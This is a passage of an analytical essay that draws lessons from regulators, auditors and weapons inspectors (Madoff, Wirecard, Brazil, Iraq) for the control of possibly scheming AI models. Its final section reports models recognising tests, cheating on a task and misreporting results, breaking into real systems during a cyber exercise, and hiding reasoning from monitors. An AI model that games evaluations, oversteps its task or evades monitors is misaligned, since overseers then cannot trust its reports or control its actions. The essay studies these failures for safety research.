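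The SEC's Office of Inspector General (2009) found no evidence that anyone working on these cases had a connection with Madoff that influenced their work, and ABA Journal reports that the office found no interference by senior officials. It mostly blamed incompetence. Many of the staff had little experience of trading. They concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, an offence they understood, and when they caught him in contradictions they tended to accept his next answer. They discounted Markopolos because he was neither an employee nor an investor. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time and learned of the overlap only when he told them.

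Madoff knew there were no trades, and the SEC didn't. The SEC's staff also lacked the expertise to follow Markopolos's argument about options, though none of it was hidden from them. But they didn't need to follow it, because the depository could have told them whether the shares existed, and a junior examiner could have understood the reply. An overseer who can't judge an expert's reasoning can sometimes still test the conclusion.

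The examinations also did some harm. When potential clients hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had looked at his business, and some found that reassuring. They might have been more careful if the SEC had never examined it.

### The regulator that reported the journalists

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, acted against people who had raised concerns about Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich. Wirecard joined the country's main share index in 2018. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that staff in its Singapore office were suspected of forging contracts. The report drew on documents from Pav Gill, who had been Wirecard's senior lawyer in Asia. The share price fell sharply, and on 18 February BaFin banned new bets against the shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, whom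 it suspected of manipulating the market.

In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

BaFin put far more effort into investigating the critics' motives than into checking their claims. It had some grounds for suspicion. In 2008, critics of Wirecard's accounts had hidden their own bets against the shares, and some short sellers had placed bets shortly before the 2019 articles. Munich prosecutors had also passed on Wirecard's claim that journalists were trying to extort money from it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, approved the short-selling ban. But somebody who profits from a falling share price may still be telling the truth, and short sellers were among the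 most frequent discoverers of fraud in the American data.

BaFin also had limited authority over Wirecard. It supervised the company's bank but not the whole group, and German law required a small private body to examine the accounts first. BaFin requested that examination in February 2019, and the body still hadn't finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later. BaFin could have pressed for an answer, but it had no accounting investigators of its own on the case.

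It is harder to say how far BaFin was too close to Wirecard. In November 2020 ESMA criticised BaFin for not knowing enough about the shareholdings of its employees, some of whom had been trading Wirecard shares. ESMA also thought that BaFin's frequent and detailed reports to the finance ministry put its independence at risk. This is evidence of weak safeguards against capture, but it doesn't show that anyone at BaFin protected Wirecard for money. Officials who were merely proud of a rare German technology success might have behaved in much the same way.

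Wirecard's fraud ended when its auditor, EY, asked banks directly about the company's cash, a kind of check that nobody had made on Madoff. For years, the *Financial Times* reported, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold the cash. When EY finally contacted two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved, they said the documents were false.

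### What protection and money achieve

Gill had already left Wirecard when he went to the press, but many employees who speak up lose their jobs. In the American sample, 82% of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names said they were dismissed, resigned under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. More than a third of employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous. George Galatis, an engineer who reported problems at Northeast Utilities, said he wouldn't do it again.

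The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it illegal to punish employees of listed companies for reporting fraud. Employees' share of discoveries then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues concluded that the protection had not encouraged more of them to come forward. That inference is weak, because the auditors' share quadrupled in the same period, so the employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them had come forward. There are still good reasons to expect little from such a law. It may save an employee's current job, but it can't stop colleagues from shunning them or competitors from refusing to hire them, and it doesn't help if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud is exposed.

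The evidence for paying informants is better. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in all others. In the three cases that had been settled, the informants received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

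Health care is unusual in other ways. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees speak up more in regulated industries generally, or in companies with fewer layers of management, but neither explained the difference. They could not rule out that staff can see fraudulent billing more easily than fraudulent accounting. The 41% is also a rough figure, because the whole sample has only 26 employee cases. Still, the sums are so large that it would be surprising if they had no effect.

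Informants outside such industries had little to gain. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, lawyers, a newspaper and the government, and got only a small consulting contract in return. In 2010, partly because of the Madoff fraud, Congress let the SEC pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The SEC has since paid them more than $2 billion.

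Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers helps only if someone besides the wrongdoer knows about the deception. In most corporate frauds, other people know, because several employees usually have to help or look away. An AI model may not need accomplices, and it is uncertain whether one model would report another.

### The cost of false reports

Rewards could also attract people with nothing to report. Dyck and colleagues checked for this and found that unfounded lawsuits were, if anything, rarer in health care than elsewhere. But they counted shareholder lawsuits, which law firms bring after a share price falls, not tips from employees hoping for a reward, so their result is little evidence about false tips.

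The SEC's experience suggests that bad tips are a burden, though greed isn't always the reason people send them. In the year to September 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. So many tips from two people are easy to recognise and set aside. Plausible tips that turn out to be wrong do more harm, because someone has to investigate them, and in the meantime an honest company may lose customers or its share price may fall.

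More tips can lead to fewer discoveries. As an invented example, suppose an overseer receives 1,000 tips, 100 of them true, and has the staff to investigate 200 chosen at random. It will find about 20 frauds. If a new reward doubles the number of tips to 2,000 and raises the number of true ones to 130, the same staff will find only about 13.

Overseers can avoid this by hiring more investigators or by getting better at choosing which tips to pursue. Choosing by the informant's status or motive would have ruled out Markopolos, whom the SEC took for an outsider, and the short sellers who were right about Wirecard. Starting with tips that are easy to test is safer. Markopolos's complaint contained many pages of financial argument, but the SEC could have tested it by asking the depository one question.

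## When do closer control and punishment backfire?

An overseer who finds a violation has to decide how hard to punish it and how closely to watch afterwards. In the inspection game, a heavier fine can deter violations where a lighter one fails, and two large field studies of government audits support that idea. But elsewhere, tighter control has discouraged officials from using open procedures, and in Iraq it helped persuade the government that admitting violations was more dangerous than hiding them.

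### Mayors who feared the courts

Brazil's federal government gives municipalities money for schools, clinics and sanitation, and elected mayors decide how to spend it. In 2003 the new federal comptroller's office began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each municipality, looking at accounts, construction projects and services. The office publishes the report and sends it to the police, prosecutors, courts and local council. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

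Because the lottery drew some municipalities more than once, Avis, Ferraz and Finan could measure how an audit affects later behaviour. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017) compares municipalities that had been audited before with those audited for the first time in the same lottery. Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in the first group, counting acts such as rigging contracts and taking money for school lunches that were never delivered. They found about as much mismanagement, such as badly completed forms, in both groups.

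The true effect is probably larger, because mayors in the comparison group also heard about audits. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, but neighbours' audits made no difference where there was no local media. In 2010, when the radio announced that police had arrested the mayor of Satubinha, a local blog reported that the mayor of a neighbouring town had left in a small plane.

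Mayors had reason to fear audits, which raised the chance of a later police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for misconduct by about 20%, or roughly 30 extra cases on a base of 140. The increase came mostly in places with their own judicial district. Second-term mayors, who could not run again, did not respond clearly less than first-term mayors, which suggests that voters were not the main threat. Avis and colleagues estimate from a model of mayors' choices that legal and other non-electoral consequences explain 72% of the fall in corruption. That share is uncertain because their simpler comparisons have such wide margins of error that voters removing corrupt mayors could also explain a substantial part of the fall.

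The study counts the corruption that auditors found, so a mayor who had merely learned to hide it would look honest. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that previously audited mayors had not moved from one common form of corruption to another, or shifted spending towards sectors where auditors usually find less. When a second audit covered the same sectors as the first, it did not find less corruption there. The researchers accept that they cannot completely rule out better hiding.

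Brazilian mayors would have found it hard to prepare for audits because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, and the comptroller's office picked projects at random within each town. Chile's fish vendors learned from repeated visits which excuses inspectors accepted, whereas a Brazilian mayor mostly learned that the auditors really do come. Findings of corruption predicted later legal action, but findings of mismanagement did not. So the easiest way for a mayor to avoid trouble was to steal less, as the overseer wanted.

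### What moved when Indonesian villages expected an audit

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured theft independently of the auditors. He studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $8,800. After receiving the grant but before starting to build, some villages learned that the central audit agency was certain to examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%.

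Once the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each contained. The team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built test roads without corruption to measure how much material is normally lost during construction.

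In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, or 3% with smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls included. Nearly all the theft came from claiming more materials or labour than the village had used. Officials hardly inflated prices, which auditors can check more easily. The threat of an audit seems to account for most of the reduction, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

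Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because the audits mostly found problems that were hard to punish. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half had not kept the spending ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but a prosecutor can do little with it. In terms of the inspection game, the probability of inspection had risen to 100%, but the chance that an inspection would lead to punishment stayed well below that.

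Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which was embarrassing and could cost a village head votes. Audits deterred more when their results could do the head more damage. Where the head faced re-election within two years, the estimated share of missing money under an audit fell to about 6%.

Officials may have shifted some of their misconduct into hiring, since auditors examined records and roads but not who got the paid work. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These are large increases, given that only 30% of households had anyone working on it. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs, though he calls the evidence suggestive. Officials who expected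 scrutiny may instead have wanted workers they could rely on.

Even if the hiring was favouritism, the village was still better off. A cousin on the payroll may be the wrong person for the job, but he does at least some work on the road, and the engineers' measurements show that less money went missing overall. Displacement makes control less effective, but control backfires only if the activity that replaces the punished one is worse or harder to see.

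### How Chile's auditors discouraged auctions

Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an auction open to any qualified supplier, or sign a direct contract with a supplier they choose. Auctions take more work and leave a detailed public record, and the losing bidders have a reason to complain about favouritism. Before 2011 the government had begun urging officials to hold more auctions, and the national comptroller's staff assumed that audits would, if anything, encourage this.

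Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found the opposite. In 2011 and 2012 the comptroller gave each public body a secret score for its importance, and cutoffs in that score helped decide which bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff closely resembled those just below it, but auditors were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to visit the ones above. In the audit year, the share of spending that went through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower at bodies just above the cutoff than at those just below, and the share that went through direct contracts was higher by nearly as much.

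These figures compare bodies on either side of the cutoff. The effect of an audit itself must be bigger, because being above the cutoff led to an audit for fewer than one in five of them. A simple adjustment for this gives a fall in auctions of 38 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on those numbers because they are very imprecise, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

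The direct contracts that replaced auctions were harder to oversee. Officials cited an emergency to justify over half of the increase in direct contracts, and auditors find that claim difficult to disprove later. Officials moved away from auctions with more than three bidders and towards contracts that required only one quote. They also gave more business to small firms, local firms and firms that had already sold to the same body. Prices appear to have risen too, although the researchers could compare them for only some products.

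The reason was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 checks aimed at auctions and between four and seven aimed at direct contracts. In 2015 the comptroller ran extra audits of 105 contracts for the researchers and recorded every check. Auctions received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found about twice as many infractions in them. Most of the difference arose when contracts were awarded, the stage where the two procedures differ most, so it probably wasn't because auctions were used for more troublesome purchases.

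Suppose a careful official makes a mistake on 2% of the steps that auditors check. An auction with 50 checked steps produces one infraction on average, and a direct contract with 20 produces 0.4. The official therefore has an incentive to choose the direct contract, which avoids 60% of the infractions even if the official is no more careful or honest. A comptroller that judged its own work by the number of infractions would see an improvement.

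Formal penalties were rare, but officials had to explain infractions to their superiors and worried about their careers. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. Only 27% of those invited answered, so the figure may not represent all officers. Still, this concern helps explain why a list of paperwork errors could change how officers bought things. In Brazil, by contrast, such errors had no measurable legal consequences.

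The shift was about half as large in the second year. Gerardino and colleagues suggest this was partly because unaudited bodies later made the same shift, either after audits of their own or after hearing about other bodies' audits. If so, the gap between the two groups narrowed partly because the distortion spread, which would not be reassuring.

The officials had learned which procedure exposed them to more criticism, and the comptroller could have worked that out from its own checklist. An overseer in this position can check the same number of steps in each procedure, look harder at claimed emergencies, or treat minor slips in an auction more leniently. If auditors check fewer steps, they will probably miss some infractions. But if they try to find as many infractions as possible in each auction, officials may hold few auctions.

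### When control costs goodwill

Overseers want some things from agents that are hard to enforce, such as initiative and candour. A chief executive may tell a tough board less because he fears it will overrule him. People may also hold back simply because they dislike being controlled.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with students in Zurich who played a game for money. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal. The principal received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when forced, so requiring the minimum should have earned the principal more points.

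Agents gave 23 points on average when the principal left them free, but only 17.5 when the principal required them to give at least 10. When the minimum was 20, the two averages were nearly the same. Many agents took the requirement as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum than when the principal chose to impose it, which suggests that they minded the principal's decision more than the rule itself.

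Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated the game four times with smaller minimums, with 476 students. They again found that control reduced what many agents gave voluntarily, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something. Control therefore probably does make many agents give less voluntarily, but the original result, in which that loss exceeded the gain, is a poor general guide.

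In this game, control benefits the principal only if enough of the agents are selfish. Suppose a minimum of 10 makes selfish agents give 10 instead of nothing, and generous agents give 25 instead of 40. Since gifts are doubled, the principal receives 20 more from each selfish agent and 30 less from each generous one, so control helps if more than 60% of agents are selfish. Agents who were never going to cooperate have no goodwill to lose, so control is a concern mainly when overseers treat a mostly willing group as suspects.

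The game also differs from most oversight because an agent who gives nothing has broken no rule and has nothing to hide. Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer. In a second part of Olken's experiment, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Olken found that this did little on average to reduce theft. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that it reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but not in villages with one.

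Official control seems to have driven out voluntary help here. Villagers who knew that government auditors were coming may have decided that they could stay at home, which is a likelier explanation than hurt feelings. Whatever the cause, an overseer who adds an official check should not assume that informal checks will continue.

### Iraq's reasons for hiding weapons it no longer had

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, was to verify this, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear part. Inspectors could go anywhere. Severe economic sanctions would remain until the Council was satisfied, and Iraq's leaders feared further military attack.

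This pressure achieved its main aim of getting Iraq to get rid of the weapons, but the way Iraq did so caused trouble. In the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) uses captured Iraqi records to reconstruct the leadership's thinking. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, decided that Iraq should declare only what outsiders already knew. He told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already."

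Iraq's weapons scientists had recommended disclosing the weapons programmes at once, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Within months, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment that had no use except in a nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials denied having such a programme, then admitted it a few days later.

Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons, and biological ones that the inspectors had not found. In 1991 it secretly destroyed these, along with many of the records. Officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons. UNSCOM worked by accounting for every item, but nobody could count shells that Iraq had blown up or measure chemicals it had poured into the ground, so when Iraq began to admit the destruction in 1992, it could no longer prove how much it had destroyed.

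*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the resulting trap for Iraq, which could not get the sanctions lifted while it denied everything, but made lifting them less likely with each new admission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions do a government 10 units of harm and confessing adds a penalty of 3 units. If confessing raises the chance of relief from 10% to 50%, it avoids 4 units of harm on average, which is more than the penalty, so the government confesses. If confessing raises the chance only to 20%, it avoids 1 unit on average, and the government stays silent.

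Harsher sanctions can get the government to confess in that second case, but only if they exceed 30. If confession doesn't improve the chance of relief, no sanctions are harsh enough. If confession makes relief less likely, harsher sanctions give the government more reason to hide.

In the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence that Iraq had had a biological weapons programme, Iraq's leaders argued about whether to admit it. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounts the debate in a lecture at Oxford. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit the programme and end the matter. Kamil thought an admission would make the inspectors reopen every file they had closed and make the sanctions permanent. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had made large quantities of biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons, which was hard to believe.

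Kamil fled to Jordan in August and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. His former colleagues did not know what he would reveal, so they had nothing to gain by holding back what he knew. They packed documents, computer disks and photographs into boxes, put them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended the year Kamil fled.

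At the time it had the opposite effect. The boxes showed that Iraq had hidden more than the inspectors suspected, so it seemed reasonable to assume that it was still hiding more. UNSCOM opened a new investigation into how Iraq concealed things. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors. The inspectors left in 1998.

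### Who was to blame for the disbelief?

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, under a resolution that threatened serious consequences, and Iraq sent the UN thousands of pages about its past weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. Officials in many countries that opposed the war had also believed Iraq might have some.

The suspicion was reasonable at first. Braut-Hegghammer quotes a CIA assessment from October 1991 that attributed Iraq's obstruction more to a wish to keep its options open than to fear of exposing past conduct. She considers this sensible, given what inspectors had just caught Iraq doing. But hardly anyone seriously reconsidered the assessment as Iraq's conduct changed, which was a mistake. By 1992 inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region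 and that the remaining work was accounting.

She also stresses disorder inside Iraq. When Saddam decided to cooperate, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some scientists kept designs for uranium centrifuges in their gardens, hoping to profit from them later or waiting for the regime to fall. Saddam repeatedly asked his officials to confirm that Iraq had no active programmes. He was thus an overseer who lacked information about his own subordinates, and foreign governments misread the evidence when they treated every hidden document as his decision.

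Pauly thinks this account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He thinks the governments applying the pressure never gave Iraq good reason to believe that compliance would end it. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that the strategy could work only if there was a credible prospect of lifting sanctions, and that American politics made this impossible.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, judged Saddam more harshly, concluding that his regime had wanted to keep the ability to rebuild its weapons while appearing to cooperate. That may well have been true at first. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, initially thought the cover-ups were meant to protect a future bomb project, but by 1993 he saw them more as a reaction to foreign pressure. An inspector can sometimes establish what a state possesses,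 but that is a different question from what its leader would like to possess in ten years, and the two were badly confused in Iraq.

The inspectors had the expertise to understand Iraq's programmes, so Iraq's advantage over them was in information. The advantage was unusual because, after 1991, the Iraqis could not have shared all of that information even if they had all wanted to, since they had destroyed some of the records.

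### Why inspectors believed South Africa

South Africa also disarmed in secret, dismantling its six nuclear devices in 1990 and 1991 without telling anyone abroad. It then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme to parliament only in March 1993, after officials had shredded the weapon designs.

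The IAEA nevertheless found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. The most important difference from Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was that a nuclear weapon's highly enriched uranium survives dismantling. South Africa had put the uranium back into storage, so inspectors could measure it and compare the amount with the enrichment plant's daily operating records. Matching the two took a lot of work, and some uncertainty always remains in such calculations.

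| | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons destroyed in secret | Chemical and biological weapons, 1991 | Six nuclear devices, 1990–91 |
| How the truth came out | In pieces, mostly after inspectors or a defector had exposed it | In a speech by the president |
| What inspectors could verify | Sites, equipment and weapons that Iraq handed over or they found | The uranium from the weapons, production records and former weapons sites |
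| What they could not verify | How much Iraq had secretly destroyed | What the weapons had looked like in detail |
| What leaders expected from disclosure | Continued sanctions, perhaps an attack | Better relations with other countries |

South Africa's government also had better reasons to talk. It was ending apartheid and wanted to rejoin the world economy, and no foreign power was threatening to invade over the weapons. Inspectors had not spent two years catching its officials in lies. With so many differences between the two countries, nobody can say how much each one mattered. South Africa's case shows that a country can destroy its weapons in secret, confess late and still be trusted, provided that inspectors have something left to measure.

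It is harder to say what Iraq's overseers should have done differently. France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Gradual relief would have given Iraq's leaders some evidence that cooperation brought benefits. But it would also have rewarded a government that was still lying in 1995, and might have funded whatever that government did next.

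An overseer can reduce this problem by punishing concealment more heavily than the original offence, and by announcing this before agents have to choose whether to confess. Leniency for those who confess weakens the deterrent against a first violation, so it is better suited to misconduct that has already stopped than to misconduct an agent might still begin. The overseer can also require agents to keep the evidence. After his capture, Saddam admitted to his American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

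## How far do these findings apply to AI models that may be scheming?

Google DeepMind has used the record of human oversight to argue that an AI model was safe. In 2025 its researchers published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning a structured argument that it was safe enough for a particular use. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had the wrong goals. That would require both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human, they wrote, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

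The researchers based the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. One of their premises was that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". They reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they worked for, so a model under similar oversight would have to be equally skilled to succeed.

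Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for the evidence behind this premise and found very little. A diagram in the safety case mentioned "threat modelling and examples", but the text contained only a short paragraph asserting the point. They also found examples of large losses caused without stealth. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

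Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not how often a saboteur could get one past them. The French bank Société Générale, which the review mentions only briefly, is a closer match. In January 2008 it lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets by a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden them with fictitious trades. He had earlier worked in the department that processed trades, so he knew how the bank checked them. This gave him an information advantage, though he was probably not one of the world's most skilled deceivers.

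DeepMind's researchers had listed several weaknesses of the comparison. For example, a model may act too fast for people to intervene, and a company may supervise it less closely than it would an employee to save money. It is also unclear whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided how to use the model. But the argument depended on the premise, and no one had shown it to be true.

AI control protocols aim to let people use a model while preventing serious harm, even if the model is scheming. Whether their designers can learn from boards and inspectors depends on how closely a model resembles the agents those overseers dealt with.

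### How models differ from people

| | Human agent | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying a decision | The overseer can only ask about it afterwards | The developer can rerun the model from any point and change what it sees |
| Looking inside | Interviews, emails and memos | Written reasoning, which may be incomplete, and rough readings of internal activity |
| Correction | Persuasion, training or dismissal | Retraining, which may also teach the model what its overseers reward |
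| Memory of past checks | Someone who has met an inspector remembers it | A new copy usually starts without such memories, but training can pass on the lesson |
| Speed and volume | One person's working day | Possibly more output than people can read |
| Colleagues | Different people, who may disagree | Copies, which may all have the same fault |
| Something to lose | Wages, reputation, career, liberty | None of these, and perhaps nothing the overseer knows about |

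Barrett and colleagues give speed, scale, volume and shared faults as reasons to distrust the comparison with employees. The row on memory is an inference from how developers usually run models. Memory matters because fish vendors in Chile learned from repeated visits how to hide hake. A model without memory of earlier checks could not learn that way, unless the checks became part of its training.

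The overseer's ability to rerun and inspect the agent has no human equivalent, and Anthropic used it extensively in 2026.

### An investigation that no board could carry out

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

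Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. In July Anthropic largely accepted this claim and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. Federal examiners had made a similar mistake when they accepted Carrie Tolstedt's explanation for 700 complaints at Wells Fargo, but Anthropic's researchers could go back and test the model's explanation.

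The researchers first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then reran the model from chosen points and added signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to write that it might be harming real systems, but it carried on about as often as before. When they added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

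The researchers also reminded the model which systems were within the limits of its task. When the reminder came immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When it took three more steps after the reminder first, it stopped in only 40%. The effect of hospital inspections in the United States also faded soon after the inspectors left, but the following week couldn't be rerun to measure how quickly.

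Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is misalignment without scheming, under the definition used here. The conclusion is less certain for Mythos 5, because readings of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently.

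Wells Fargo's directors were missing a number, whereas Anthropic had the complete record and could rerun it at will. Yet Anthropic still cannot say with confidence what Mythos 5 believed. The model did not outwit its investigators, so a capability advantage hardly explains their uncertainty. The closest human parallel is an overseer who has every document and is still unsure what the agent wanted, as happened with Saddam Hussein after his regime fell.

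### Unpredictable checks and models that recognise tests

In Chile, randomly timed inspections gave vendors a reason to comply every day. Timing should matter less with an AI model, because a developer can record everything it does and use software to check the record. It matters more whether the model can detect when it is being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's cars could.

Models have quickly become better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American competitors within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

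But recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they responded to similar ones in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behaviour, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. A false description of what the test measured pushed its behaviour in the opposite direction from a true one.

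All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the reverse of what happened with diesel cars. The gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. One plausible explanation is that a model might push past a warning it would otherwise heed if it thinks it will be scored on finishing the job. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is.

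Newer models may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which cheating was easy. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from a single task. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

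peralice almost overlooked some of the cheating. An automated grader had flagged several of Fable 5.2's solutions, but the model's own account of them was so reasonable that the grader seemed to be at fault. On a closer look, the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

One reason unpredictable checks work also applies to AI models. A check that a model cannot recognise should reveal its ordinary behaviour, just as it would a vendor's. The possibility of a hidden check also deterred the vendors, but none of these experiments tested whether it deters models.

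An overseer can also compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did with models and Zou did with air pollution. But a schemer waiting for a rare opportunity would behave well in both, so the comparison would show no gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial audits. Combining them makes sense when each method misses something different.

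### When the agent helps to write the record

A model partly controls what its overseers read, much as local officials controlled some air pollution monitors. Developers commonly have a second AI model review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well this works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In a May 2026 report based on interviews with 25 experts, AISI warned that monitorability was likely to decline. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

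One of those properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they also more often got a forbidden action past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

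The models left content out of their reasoning because the researchers told them to. Ifeng (凤凰网) notes that the report has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The tests therefore show what models can do, but not that any of them is scheming. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

Making models more capable may drive the trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better basic training to more reasoning without written steps, and further training with rewards to more control over what a model writes. These are imperfect measures of monitorability. If they are roughly right, greater capability gives a model an information advantage, because it can do more reasoning without writing it down and so leaves its overseer less to read. In the human cases, an agent's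 secrets rarely grew with its intelligence. Wells Fargo's managers, for example, deleted a line from a presentation, which took no special talent.

### Penalties, and what training teaches

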